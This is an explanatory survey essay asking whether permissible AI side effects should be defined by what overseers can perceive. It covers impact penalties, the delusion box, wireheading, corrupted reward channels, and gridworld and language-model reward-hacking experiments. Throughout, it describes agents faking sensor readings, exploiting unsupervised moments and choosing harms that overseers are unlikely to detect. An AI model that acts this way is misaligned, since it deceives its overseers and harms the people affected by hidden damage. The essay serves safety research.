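# Should permissible AI side effects be defined relative to what overseers can perceive?

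## The question: side effects, observers and what observers miss

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI system makes to the world that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalize broken vases, but nobody can list in advance everything in a room that a robot could damage.

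Whether a change is a side effect depends on the task. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, describes a side effect as a disruption that the agent did not need to cause in order to reach its objective. Breaking a vase is a side effect for a robot that carries boxes, because it can walk around the vase, but breaking eggs is not a side effect for a robot that makes omelettes. Some researchers define side effects as bad. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) studies only undesired effects, such as those of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The neutral sense is more useful for asking which side effects are permissible, because it does not assume that they are bad.

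One possible answer is a perception-relative definition, under which a side effect counts only if the people overseeing the AI perceive it or could perceive it. This has some appeal, since people can judge only what they can perceive. The worry is that it permits unseen harmful changes, and that an AI trained under it may come to favour such changes.

### States, observations and overseers

The state is how the world is at a given moment, whether or not anyone is looking. An observation is what a person or sensor receives from that state, such as a camera image, a log file or a laboratory reading. The overseer is the person or system that judges the AI's conduct from observations, and those judgements are used to train or correct the AI.

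Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the link between states and observations with P(o | s), the probability of seeing observation o when the state is s. In their example, an AI assistant is installing software for a user and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. A user who finds no error message cannot tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation, because P(no error message | s) equals 1 in both states.

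Any penalty computed from that observation alone is therefore the same in both states. Studying the same log more closely will not help, so the overseer needs either another observation or a reason to believe one state is more likely.

The same notation gives the chance that an overseer notices a change:

P(noticed | s) = Σ P(o | s),

where the sum runs over the observations that would alert the overseer. For a smashed vase in the middle of an office this is close to 1. For solvent in the soil under the building it is close to 0.

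To notice a side effect, though, an overseer must both perceive it and recognize that it is undesirable, and either step can fail. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may register the scratch it has made on a wall without knowing that the scratch is undesirable. Overseers have the same problem. An office manager may watch a robot empty a bucket into a drain without knowing where the drain leads.

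It also matters whose perception is at issue. In *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout proposed penalising a robot for changes in its own beliefs about the objects around it, but noted that this could fail if the robot did not grasp that objects persist out of sight. It could set a bad effect in motion, look away, and later take the result for a new object. A better model of the world might fix this, but it would not help an overseer who sees less than the robot does. Lang and colleagues study that case, in which the AI has access to the full state and the human evaluator has only observations.

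### Impact penalties and baselines

A common proposal for limiting side effects is an impact penalty, a term subtracted from the AI's score in proportion to how much it changes the world:

score = task reward − λ · d(s, b).

Here s is the state the AI brings about, b is the baseline world it is compared with, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the weight given to that difference.

Choosing the baseline b is hard. If b is the starting state, the robot has a reason to resist every change, including natural changes and those that people make. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest comparing against a world in which the robot had behaved passively, but they note that suddenly doing nothing would not really be passive for a robot holding a heavy box. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) distinguish a baseline in which the AI never acted from one in which it stops acting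 now. The first baseline can give the AI a reason to undo its earlier work, even if this causes harm. The second fails for a self-driving car about to enter a bend, because the car would crash if it did nothing.

In the formula, d compares states, but nobody has direct access to states, so whoever builds the penalty has to compare something else. If they compare camera images, the penalty becomes perception-relative, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should be.

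The shift can also go from perception to state. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) introduces side effects as changes that "negatively surprise" the user, which suggests that they depend on what the user finds out, but its formal rule is about the state of the world. It describes the world by features, such as whether the carpet is clean or the door is open, and sorts them into those the robot may change, those it may not, and those whose status it does not know. The robot must leave the last group alone until the user gives permission. Dirtying the carpet without permission breaks the rule even if the user would never have looked at it.

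### Three readings of "what overseers can perceive"

"What overseers can perceive" can mean what they do notice, what they could notice with specified instruments in a specified time, or what they would object to if fully informed. Arguments about perception-relative definitions often depend on which meaning a person has in mind.

Actual notice is the easiest test to apply. Amodei and colleagues give two such signals for a cleaning robot, which are whether dirt is visible on the floor and whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. But the test makes permissibility depend on who happens to be around, so the same spill is acceptable on a Friday night but not on a Monday morning. It also lets the robot influence the verdict by sweeping a mess under the rug.

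Less obviously, some changes do harm because nobody sees them. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, study side effects on what people know or believe. In their simulated kitchen, a robot cooks first and a person comes in afterwards. The person cannot see the robot's actions or the inside of a closed cupboard. A robot rewarded only for its own task put all the utensils and dishes into whichever cupboard was quickest to reach. The person then looked for the dishes in the old place and lost 7 points, or never finished if their habit was to check only one cupboard. In another run the robot knocked down a "Wet Floor" sign, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. A robot trained as though the person could see everything also knocked the sign down. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot according to how well the person would do with limited sight,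 the person lost nothing in any of the five tests. These are toy experiments, and the researchers wrote the person's possible habits by hand. Still, a rule that exempts changes the person does not see at the time would exempt the moved dishes and the fallen sign.

Possible notice removes the dependence on luck by fixing the instruments and the time in advance. Amodei and colleagues also give an example of this when they ask how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. That is a much better test than a glance from the doorway, but it is still limited to what the user can perceive, and a user who spends a few hours in an office will not find out what is in the groundwater.

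US food law provides a detailed example of a limit defined by what tests can detect. A statute allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a cancer-causing drug for farm animals only if approved methods of examination will find "no residue" of it in the edible parts. From 1987, the agency counted residue as none if it was below the level that corresponded to a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk in test animals, even if a laboratory could detect it. Department of Justice lawyers concluded in 1995 that any detected residue counts as residue. The FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) therefore replaced the risk test with a requirement that the approved method detect no residue.

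On its face this definition is perception-relative and names the instrument, but the risk of harm determines how sensitive that instrument must be. The method has to detect the drug at or below a concentration that the agency derives from the same one-in-a-million risk, so a drug company cannot pass by submitting an insensitive test. This seems to be about the best that a definition based on possible notice can do, and it depends on the regulator already knowing which substance to look for and how much of it is dangerous. With the side effects of a general-purpose AI, that knowledge is often missing.

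Informed objection is the reading that does not depend on perception. If the overseer knows the whole state, P(o | s) drops out of the rule, leaving a function from states to objections. This is a state-based definition in which the overseer supplies the values. It handles hidden pollution correctly, since people who knew about the solvent would object to it. But nobody is ever fully informed, so someone, possibly the AI itself, has to estimate what an informed person would say. The definition also needs an account of what being informed involves, because a person given a complete list of displaced molecules would learn little from it.

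### Defining a rule and enforcing it

Overseers' perception can help define which side effects are permissible, and it can help catch the impermissible ones. People who defend a role for perception may mean only the second, which is far easier to defend.

Drinking-water regulation in the United States separates whether a contaminant is harmful from whether inspectors can measure it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *How EPA Regulates Drinking Water Contaminants* (2024) that it first sets a health goal for each contaminant, the level at which no known or anticipated harm to health would occur, with a margin of safety. The EPA sets this goal without considering what laboratories can detect, and water systems sometimes cannot meet it. The agency then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible. Where no reliable and affordable method can measure a contaminant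 at the levels that matter, the agency instead requires a procedure, such as filtration and disinfection, so that the contaminant is still regulated.

Suppose an overseer catches only one in twenty of a robot's solvent spills. If spills are forbidden whether or not the overseer notices them, this is a defect in enforcement, which better sensors or a required procedure for handling solvent could help correct. But if a side effect is impermissible only when the overseer can perceive it, the robot did nothing wrong in the other nineteen cases and there is nothing to correct.

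Training blurs the distinction because an AI that learns from penalties learns from the ones its overseers actually impose, whatever the written rule says. A good definition is therefore not enough, and some of the later research deals with enforcement, including experiments since 2023 on telling tampered measurements from real success.

### Two errors a definition can make

The obvious error is to ignore unseen harm, but a definition can also err by forbidding trivial physical changes that nobody has reason to mind. Definitions based on the state are prone to this second error. Naiff and Goel observe that every action changes the world in an enormous number of ways at the atomic level, nearly all of them insignificant. A rule against changing the state, taken literally, would forbid everything the robot could do.

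Looking only at large objects does not solve this. In an example that Naiff and Goel take from earlier work, an AI calculates that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance and that the planets will be noticeably out of place in a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be a much smaller effect. The result also depends on how the state is described. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or as one that is always changing. The FDA described a practical version of the difficulty in 1987, when it explained that it could not conclude that any substance would leave no trace in food.

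So something has to filter the state. Filtering by perception would immediately exclude changes to individual atoms, but detectability and harm are different properties, which go together fairly well for furniture and rather badly for poisons. Naiff and Goel describe one proposal that equates having no impact with being undetectable, and Stuart Armstrong's work on low impact between 2012 and 2017 explored whether a change that nobody can detect is harmless. A perception-relative rule can permit harms that nobody detects and also forbid detectable changes that pose very little risk. The FDA's detection test, for example, excludes a drug whose residue shows up in the approved assay, even when the cancer risk is below one in a million. The serious alternative is probably to filter the state by what people have reason to care about, though that is hard to specify.

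### An illustrative example

In this example with invented numbers, a cleaning robot has two equally fast plans for finishing its job. One breaks a vase, which does 10 units of harm, and the overseer always notices. The other pours used solvent where it seeps into the groundwater, which does 100 units of harm, and the overseer notices with probability 0.05. When a penalty applies, it equals the harm, and the robot picks the plan with the lower expected penalty.

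| Plan | Harm | Chance of notice | Expected penalty if only noticed harm counts | Expected penalty if the state counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Pour solvent into groundwater | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 100 |

The robot pours the solvent if only noticed harm counts, but breaks the vase if the state counts. It doesn't need to want to deceive anyone to do this, because 5 is less than 10.

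The order flips at a detection probability of 0.1, where the expected penalty for the solvent is also 10. This threshold gives a way to check a rule based on possible notice. If the rule requires a test of nearby wells that would find the solvent 90% of the time, the expected penalty is 90 and the robot leaves the groundwater alone. If the test would find it 8% of the time, the expected penalty is 8 and the robot still pours. Under informed objection the penalty is 100, the same as for the state.

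An overseer who defines the harm by the state of the world but detects only one spill in twenty could try setting a penalty of 2,000 for each detected spill, which makes the expected penalty 0.05 × 2,000 = 100. This works as long as the probability of detection stays at 0.05. If the robot can reduce it to 0.005 by pouring at night, the expected penalty falls to 10, the same as for the vase. Penalizing the amount of solvent in the ground would remove the robot's incentive to pour at night, but someone would then have to work out that amount without having seen the solvent poured.

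## 2011 to 2018: from goals about sensor readings to goals about their causes

In reinforcement learning, an AI system receives a number called the reward after each action and learns to maximize its total reward. The reward may come from a program or from a person pressing a button, but for the AI it is one more input, like a camera image. A goal computed from such inputs is called an observation-based objective. Between 2011 and 2018, several researchers worked out how these objectives fail once an AI can interfere with its own inputs, and looked for ways to replace them with state-based objectives, which are goals about the world itself or a model of it. They wrote mostly about tasks rather than side effects, but a penalty for side effects is part of the reward, so an AI that can falsify its reward can falsify the penalty too.

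### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an ideally capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They modelled this ability as a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. The world produces an observation oₑ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oₑ). Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of d. At the start d changes nothing, and the agent has to discover the box by exploring.

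They compared four agents that differ in what they maximize. A reinforcement-learning agent can set the box to output the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r + (1 − p), because even in a world with no box the agent cannot earn more than 1. Using the box is therefore better once

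p > 1 / (2 − r).

If the agent expects to earn 0.5 from its intended task, it will use the box by the time p passes 2/3. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. An agent that does well at that task needs stronger evidence that the box is there, but exploration can bring p as close to 1 as necessary.

Suppose an agent has a box that lets it rewrite its own inputs. A goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations match a pattern that counts as success, and the score halves with each step of delay. When faking the pattern takes two steps and doing the work takes five, the agent will fake it if faking has more than a 1/8 chance of succeeding. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by guessing its next input correctly, will set the box to produce something easy to guess. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because it scores by ruling out hypotheses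 about its environment and cannot learn anything about the world behind the box from inputs it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau call these arguments rather than proofs, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent would not help much with side effects, since it may learn something about vases by breaking one.

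The reinforcement-learning agent is also the most worrying of the four, because it needs to falsify only the reward and can still observe everything else accurately. Such an AI could erase the penalty for a solvent spill while knowing exactly where the solvent went. It might also remain active afterwards. In a special case where the environment can rewrite the agent's code, Ring and Orseau argue that this agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

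### Scoring plans, then scoring models

One response is the observation-utility agent, which scores possible futures with the utility function it has now. That function assigns a value to whole histories of observations and actions. Dewey (2011) proposed this agent in *Learning What to Value*, arguing that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not a goal that people share.

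Suppose a cleaning robot could solder its reward wire so that it always reads 1. A reinforcement-learning robot would rate this plan highly because it predicts what the wire will read afterward. An observation-utility robot would use its present utility function to evaluate a future with a soldered wire and a dirty floor, and would find no gain. It therefore has no incentive to tamper with the part that does the scoring.

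Dewey also allowed the agent to be uncertain about which utility function is right. As *Value learners & wireheading* sets out his rule, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the outer sum runs over possible future histories h and the inner one over candidate utility functions U. The agent can thus learn what to value from what it observes.

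Two problems remain. The function still takes observations as its input, so a film of a clean floor can score as well as a clean floor, unless the designer thought to mark down the action of playing the film. And because P(U | h) depends on the history, an agent may be able to steer the evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes direct wireheading, in which an agent falsifies its inputs to satisfy a fixed utility function, from shifting the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. (The word comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate a wire in their brains.)

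In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposes scoring the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. He uses his dogs, which are out of sight, as an example. He cannot hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and therefore judges that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film would change what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

Hibbard's agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for short programs. It then scores the hidden states z that q implies:

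u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z).

Here z is a latent variable, which the agent infers as a cause of its observations. In one of his two worked examples, a variable in the world keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. If it leaves its sensor alone, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its sensor, it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5. Self-deception lowers the agent's score here because it needs to know the true state to guess reliably.

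The result depends on the agent's need to keep observing, and Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. He also supports the result with examples rather than a general proof. His argument gives the agent a reason to keep its own view accurate but not an overseer's, and the overseer's view is the one that matters if an overseer decides which side effects count.

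Model-based utility also creates a new difficulty, because the designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as "John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent can later find something in its model that corresponds to Smith and his health. Hibbard accepts that this search may fail, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write workable specifications. The model must also be accurate. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. He reasonably regards this as a simpler failure than wireheading, but a robot that models a storm drain as a sewer will pollute a river even if its goal is a good one.

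Defining the goal over states instead of observations does not by itself prevent self-deception. A camera is part of the world, so "the camera shows a clean floor" is a fact about the state. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* shows this formally with a utility function over states that include the agent's own delusion. The function gives the highest possible utility to any state in which the delusion fixes the reward at 1. A footnote records Hibbard's objection that his own utility functions are different in spirit. He seems to be right about his examples, whose goals concern variables outside the sensors, but the designer then has to pick out the right variables.

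### Gloves and images of gloves

Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, calls this task the problem of environmental goals. In its article *Environmental goals*, a designer wants an AI to put an apricot on a plate. The AI has a camera, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot. This works as long as providing a real apricot is the only practical way to get the button pressed. It fails if the AI can easily make a fake apricot, take over the button, change how the button press reaches it, or take over the reward channel.

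Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* gives a similar example in which someone holds a glove in front of a webcam and presses a button to mark it as a positive instance. If the AI learns the goal "images that look like gloves", it can succeed by showing the webcam a picture of a glove on a monitor. The designer wants the AI to work out what caused the image and adopt a goal about that cause. But the AI receives information about the glove, or anything else the designer could point to, only through the camera and the button.

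Extra training does not obviously help, as Arbital shows with a toy problem. Let E₁ be 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if not. During training, the designer restricts the AI to weak actions, and within that range the reward always equals E₁. Once the designer lifts the restriction, stronger actions can produce reward more easily without an apricot. An AI trained by standard methods would probably make apricots at first and switch to the easier methods later. Because the reward always equaled E₁ in training, the training data fits "make E₁ equal 1" and "make the reward equal 1" equally well.

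A solution to the toy problem must get the AI to use its stronger actions to produce apricots more effectively. Freezing the AI's learning does not count as a solution. Neither does giving it a sensor that it can never interfere with, because a sufficiently capable AI could interfere with any sensor. Arbital describes two approaches. In the first, the designer uses statistical methods for finding latent causes to identify E₁ while the AI is still passive, and then makes E₁ the goal. In the second, the designer uses another signal to mark fake ways of earning reward, later switches that signal off, and hopes that the AI has learned to avoid fakes in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the second approach was easier to try but less likely to address the underlying problem. An AI that had learned only not to interfere with the button itself might keep following the button if someone else interfered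 with it.

### Why the labels fit the wrong concept

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes three ways to teach an AI a goal about the environment, with bridge building as the example.

The simplest way to give an AI the goal of building a bridge is to train a classifier to distinguish recordings of successful bridge-building from all other recordings, and then have the AI seek a positive classification. The AI can get one by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. The designer can add this trick to the training set as a negative example, but cannot think of every trick in advance, and the AI may keep learning new ones after the classifier has stopped changing.

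Demski's second approach is close to Hibbard's. The AI learns a model of the world purely by trying to predict well, and a separate classifier takes the state of that model as input. If the AI considers a new trick, the classifier can reject it because no bridge would exist. The designer can also preserve the goal when the AI's model of physics changes by retraining the classifier on the same examples, described in the new terms.

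But people supply the labels, and the labelling is also an event in the world that the AI models. The classifier may therefore learn "what people labelled as a bridge in this training set" instead of "a bridge". Some invented cases show why the data cannot favour the intended concept:

| Case | Label given | Verdict of "a bridge" | Verdict of "labelled as a bridge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone bridge shown in training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
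| Video of a bridge shown in training | No | No | No |
| Painted stage set that fools the labeller | Yes | No | Yes |
| New bridge built after training | None | Yes | No |

The two concepts classify the new bridge differently, but it has no label. The concept "labelled as a bridge" matches every existing label by definition. More negative examples therefore rule out videos, models and paintings without ever counting against this concept. Only an example labelled both yes and no could refute it.

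Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. In an example on Arbital, one person places objects on a pedestal while another presses a button for each strawberry. The second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button for a scarf. A concept about strawberries cannot account for that label, but a concept about whatever causes the button to be pressed can. In general, concepts about later steps in the chain from object to label fit the labels better, because later steps reflect everything that happened earlier.

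A preference for simple concepts could offset this, up to a point. Suppose 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the intended concept accounts for them as random errors with a 1% chance per label. Specifying the labels then takes about 81 bits of information under the intended concept, and none under a concept that refers to the button press. If each extra bit in a concept's description halves its initial probability, the button concept ends up more probable unless its description is more than about 81 bits longer than the intended concept's. If no labels are wrong, both concepts fit equally well and the simpler one is more probable.

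Arbital discusses several remedies of this kind, such as limiting how complex the strawberry concept can be, or requiring the AI to keep everything it infers about the labeller in a separate part of its model. A capable learner might get around such limits with a description of the fruit so intricate that it amounts to a model of the labeller. A more cautious AI could copy the approved examples closely, even buying the same brand from the same supermarket. It could also ask which concept people meant, but it must not find out by experiment, because if it makes a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the labeller, the button press will confirm the wrong concept.

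In Demski's third approach, people judge the AI's hypotheses as well as its examples. They might consider an imaginary world with a bridge and nobody to label it, where the hypothesis "a bridge" gives the right answer but "labelled as a bridge" does not. More negative examples cannot provide this kind of feedback. The approach requires the AI to explain its learned model in terms people can understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in its own right. People's answers about imaginary worlds are also labels of a sort, so a hypothesis about those answers could still fit them all. Later researchers studied which hidden variables people care about (the "pointers problem") and how to get a model to report what sensors miss ("eliciting latent knowledge").

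The same applies to side effects. If overseers teach an AI a penalty by marking the harmful changes they notice, a penalty on changes that overseers would mark fits their labels at least as well as a penalty on all harmful changes, and it fits better if they missed any harm.

### Corrupted reward channels

Demski compared his argument to a mathematical analysis from the year before. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave each state s a true reward R(s) and a corruption function C, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

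observed reward in s = C(s, R(s)).

In "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel", a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reads 1. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

If the corruption can take any form, the problem has no solution. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the robot's readings stay the same. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so it can do well in one only by doing badly in the other, and no policy can bring the worst-case regret below half of the maximum.

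Everitt and colleagues show that an agent does not necessarily do better by treating the reward as evidence of what people want instead of as the thing to maximize, even when only a few states are corrupt and many others are good. After exploring, such an agent settles on whichever reading seems the best sign of true reward. In some worlds that reading comes from a corrupt state, and the agent cannot find out. In the environments they construct with 100 risky states, the regret is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

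Learning about a state from somewhere else does help. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot gets the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where the sensor is broken. With what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, it could ask someone in the kitchen. Suppose two states each have a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the reports the agent receives there. If the agent hears in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, both values must be correct, because a false report in both would require both to be corrupt. If the agent can hear about each state only while in it, the same two values leave three combinations of true rewards possible.

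More generally, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can check each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number that could be corrupt. If at most two reports could be bad, for example, five are enough for the good ones to outvote them. This supports giving overseers several independent views of what an AI has done. But q has to count shared blind spots as well as broken sensors, because five cameras watching an office will all miss the solvent if none can see into the soil.

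Where cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent choose at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, a method called quantilization. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, this keeps the average regret to about 0.06. They tested it in a small grid with some goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. With four goal tiles, a standard learning algorithm had an average observed reward of 0.924 but a true reward of 0.009. Quantilization with a threshold of 0.8 had an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765. With only one goal tile, its true reward at the same threshold fell to 0.049. Random choice helps when good options greatly outnumber bad ones that look good, and they may not if careless disposal is usually the quickest way to finish a job.

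Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions cannot change the corruption function. They list relaxing both assumptions as open problems. Their analysis therefore does not cover hidden pollution or redirected error messages.

### The tomato-watering gridworld

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned several of these problems into small test environments, each a grid of cells that an agent moves around. In one, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that appear watered. When the agent steps into the cell that holds a bucket, every tomato looks watered although none has changed. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

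Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket and collected high rewards while the hidden score stayed low. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the problem, so the result illustrates the delusion box more than it adds evidence for it. They acknowledge an objection to their test: the agent cannot tell the bucket from a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once, because the two give identical rewards. They propose decoupled feedback as an answer, since an agent that could learn about the bucket from outside it might detect and discard the false readings.

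Another of their gridworlds comes closer to a perception-relative rule. The agent loses 30 points for crossing a tile on the short cut to its goal, but only if a supervisor is present, as one is in half of all episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both algorithms learned to take the short cut when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections as one remedy. If the agent could not tell when the supervisor was watching, it would lose an average of 15 points per crossing, compared with 1 point for each extra step on the long route.

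Researchers still use these environments, now with language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of them, though not the tomatoes, and adds versions set in realistic work such as database migration. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the tomato grid to four models without further training:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
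|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

The gaps for three of the models are consistent with their having used the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct probably never used it, but it was not good at watering either, since the best possible hidden score is about 15. These numbers are weak evidence that the models preferred appearances to results, because Çağatan and Zhao deliberately withheld the task's purpose. The models saw a grid of symbols and a list of moves, and nobody told them that the tomatoes needed water.

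Stating the purpose can greatly improve a model's hidden score. In a different gridworld, a boat should complete laps but can earn reward by moving back and forth. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached with no instructions. They also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning on four of the other gridworlds. This raised the observed reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before trying the safe one.

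## 2012 to 2017: is a change that nobody can detect harmless?

A goal about the state of the world gives an AI less reason to falsify its sensors, but a penalty on side effects then has to specify which parts of the state count. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spent several years looking for a penalty that would not need a list of everything people value. One of his ideas was that an AI has had very little impact if nobody could later find evidence that it had ever run. This is probably the closest early work on low impact came to defining impact by what an observer can perceive, though the observer Armstrong had in mind was not human.

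### Every act moves every atom

The most literal state-based penalty counts the physical changes an AI makes. In Arbital's *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why this fails. Twitching a thumb very slightly changes the gravitational pull on atoms on the other side of the galaxy, so every action eventually affects every particle within reach. If the penalty is the number of particles affected, it takes the same maximum value D for every action:

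score = task reward − λ · D.

Subtracting the same number from every option does not change which one scores best, so the AI acts as if it had no penalty. An AI with a crude model of the world, in which most actions affect only a few things, could behave well during training, but the penalty could stop restraining it once it understood enough physics.

Measuring how far the particles move does not make the idea work, because small differences grow in chaotic systems such as the weather. About 43 doublings turn a shift the width of an atom into one of nearly a kilometre. Whatever the AI does, the air will end up arranged differently from how it would have been otherwise, so the AI will be penalised anyway. It might as well steer the air somewhere useful to it, for instance by deliberately causing a hurricane.

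Chaos is also the strongest early reason for ignoring some changes altogether. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong compares the name of the next American president with the name of a plant in his back garden. A different plant would disturb the particles around it, and within eight minutes the atoms in the sun would be in different places. Physically the plant matters as much as the president, but nobody could predict anything of interest from knowing which plant it was.

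Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, apply this to an election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice partly for that reason. The election is so close that this vote decides it, and Alice wins. Any number of trifles could have swung the result, so Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count the AI's impact as high. They judge impact by what someone could have predicted beforehand. If the breakfast did not change Alice's predicted chance of winning, the AI's impact was low.

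Yudkowsky doubted that this would work. In the comments on Armstrong's 2012 post, he imagined an AI that answers a question with "yes". The reader sneezes at the answer, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Because the AI loses score for changing the world, it then breaks out and destroys Florida in a way as close to a hurricane as possible. Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that the AI could not foresee the effect of the sneeze. He suggested thinking of a hurricane as something that happens when an odd number of a million small events occur. Suppose the AI is certain about all but n of these events and 90% sure about each of the rest. Changing one event it knows about then shifts the probability of the hurricane by 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.000014 when n is 50, so a penalty based on the AI's predictions would barely change.

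Another commenter, wedrifid, replied with an example of an effect that an AI could foresee. The question might amount to asking for the proof of a theorem, and the proof might lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Christiano's argument does not cover effects of this kind. AI Impacts, a research group, makes a similar distinction: no AI can predict chaotic motion arbitrarily well, but it may still be able to predict the statistics. So chaos justifies ignoring effects that nobody can predict even in outline, but not effects that the AI can predict and people fail to notice.

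### A penalty for having run

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's score, with its impact penalty, as

U = u − μR,

where u is the task reward, R the impact and μ the weight. They put an upper limit on u and choose a task on which the AI can easily get close to that limit. R has no limit, so success at the task can never pay for a very large impact.

Their baseline is the world in which the AI never came on. To make that world physically possible, they have the starting signal pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through and ¬X for the gas blocking it. The AI compares its predictions given X with its predictions given ¬X. The designers can make X almost certain, because a prediction that assumes ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X is. (Naiff and Goel restate the idea for single actions, comparing what an AI does with doing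 nothing.)

They also put the AI in a sealed box, to hide whether it is running rather than to confine it, because news that it had started would greatly affect the world whatever the AI did next.

Choosing μ is difficult. If μ is very high, the AI does nothing, so a designer might start there and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer could lower it a million times without result, and that the AI could then go straight from inaction to dangerous impact on the next step.

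### Twenty billion questions

R must leave out the atoms and keep what matters. Armstrong and Levinstein's first proposal is coarse-graining, in which two worlds count as the same if they agree on a long list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. To constrain a superintelligent AI they would want millions or billions of these, hence their name for the method, "twenty billion questions". If V is the full list of values in a given world, then

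R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

where the maximum runs over all possible lists.

Nobody has to measure the variables, because they only determine which worlds count as the same, and the AI estimates R from its own predictions. The definitions can also be rough. "The Shanghai closing numbers" could mean the signal on a particular wire, which would still give a value to compare in a world with no stock exchange, even if the wire carried noise or nothing. The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of the variables. An AI that already controlled the world could set them all to any value, so the penalty has to prevent it from gaining that control.

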